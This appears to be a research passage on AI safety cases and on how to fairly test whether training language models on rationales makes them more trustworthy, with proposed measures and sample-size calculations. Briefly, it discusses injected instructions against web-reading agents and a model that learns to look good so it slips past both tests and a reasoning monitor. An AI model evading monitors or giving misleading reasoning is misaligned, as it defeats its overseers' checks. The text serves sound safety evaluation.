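A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and railway engineers have long written them, and AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. A safety case has to begin with a specific claim, which fits the view that trust always concerns some stated behaviour. For the agent that reads web pages, the claim might be that planted instructions will cause a harmful action less than once in a million tasks. The developer would then have to support this claim with tests, limits on what the agent can do, and monitoring.

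Explanations can be part of the evidence, but adding them to tests may help less than it seems. Suppose the developer's tests miss 10% of dangerous behaviours, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of dangerous behaviours. If the monitor misses everything that the tests miss, both miss 10%, and reading the reasoning adds nothing. This could happen with the persuasive model, since a model that has learned to look good may pass both checks.

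This is a practical concern because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more robust than its predecessor but harder to monitor. A safety case for such a model should still hold if its chain of thought is misleading. Limits on the model's permissions meet this condition because they work regardless of what it writes.

### What a fair comparison would report

To find out whether training on rationales makes a model more trustworthy, researchers need a second model that differs only in that training, and they should put equal effort into choosing the settings of both. A third version, trained on irrelevant text of the same length, would show whether the content of the rationales matters. The comparison should then report at least these measures:

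| Measure | How to obtain it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary test items | The cost or benefit in normal use |
| Attacked accuracy | Altered inputs, and separately items with misleading spurious cues | Robustness, without relying on the drop alone |
| Calibration | Confidence compared with accuracy, on clean and attacked items | Whether the model is overconfident when it fails |
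| Faithfulness | Several interventions, such as planting hints and editing the reasoning | Whether the explanation reflects what produced the answer |
| Explanation stability | Irrelevant changes that leave the answer the same | Whether small changes give users a different reason |
| Users' error detection | Acceptance of right and wrong answers, reported separately | Whether people reject more errors or just agree more |

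The model trained without rationales has no explanations to score for faithfulness or stability. Researchers could ask it to explain its answers anyway, which would show whether training with rationales improves on the explanations a model can already give.

The user test should have three groups. The first uses the model trained without rationales. The second and third use the model trained with them, but only the third sees the explanations. Comparing the first and second groups measures how training with rationales changed the answers, and comparing the second and third measures how the explanations affect people. Comparing only the first and third would mix the two effects, so a gain from better answers could hide the harm done by misleading explanations.

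All of this needs much larger tests than researchers have often used. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on a tenth of the test items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points, researchers need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960 items

Ross and colleagues' hard subset for inference had 333 items. Researchers would need about 2,000 for each kind of attack or spurious cue. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by a few points.
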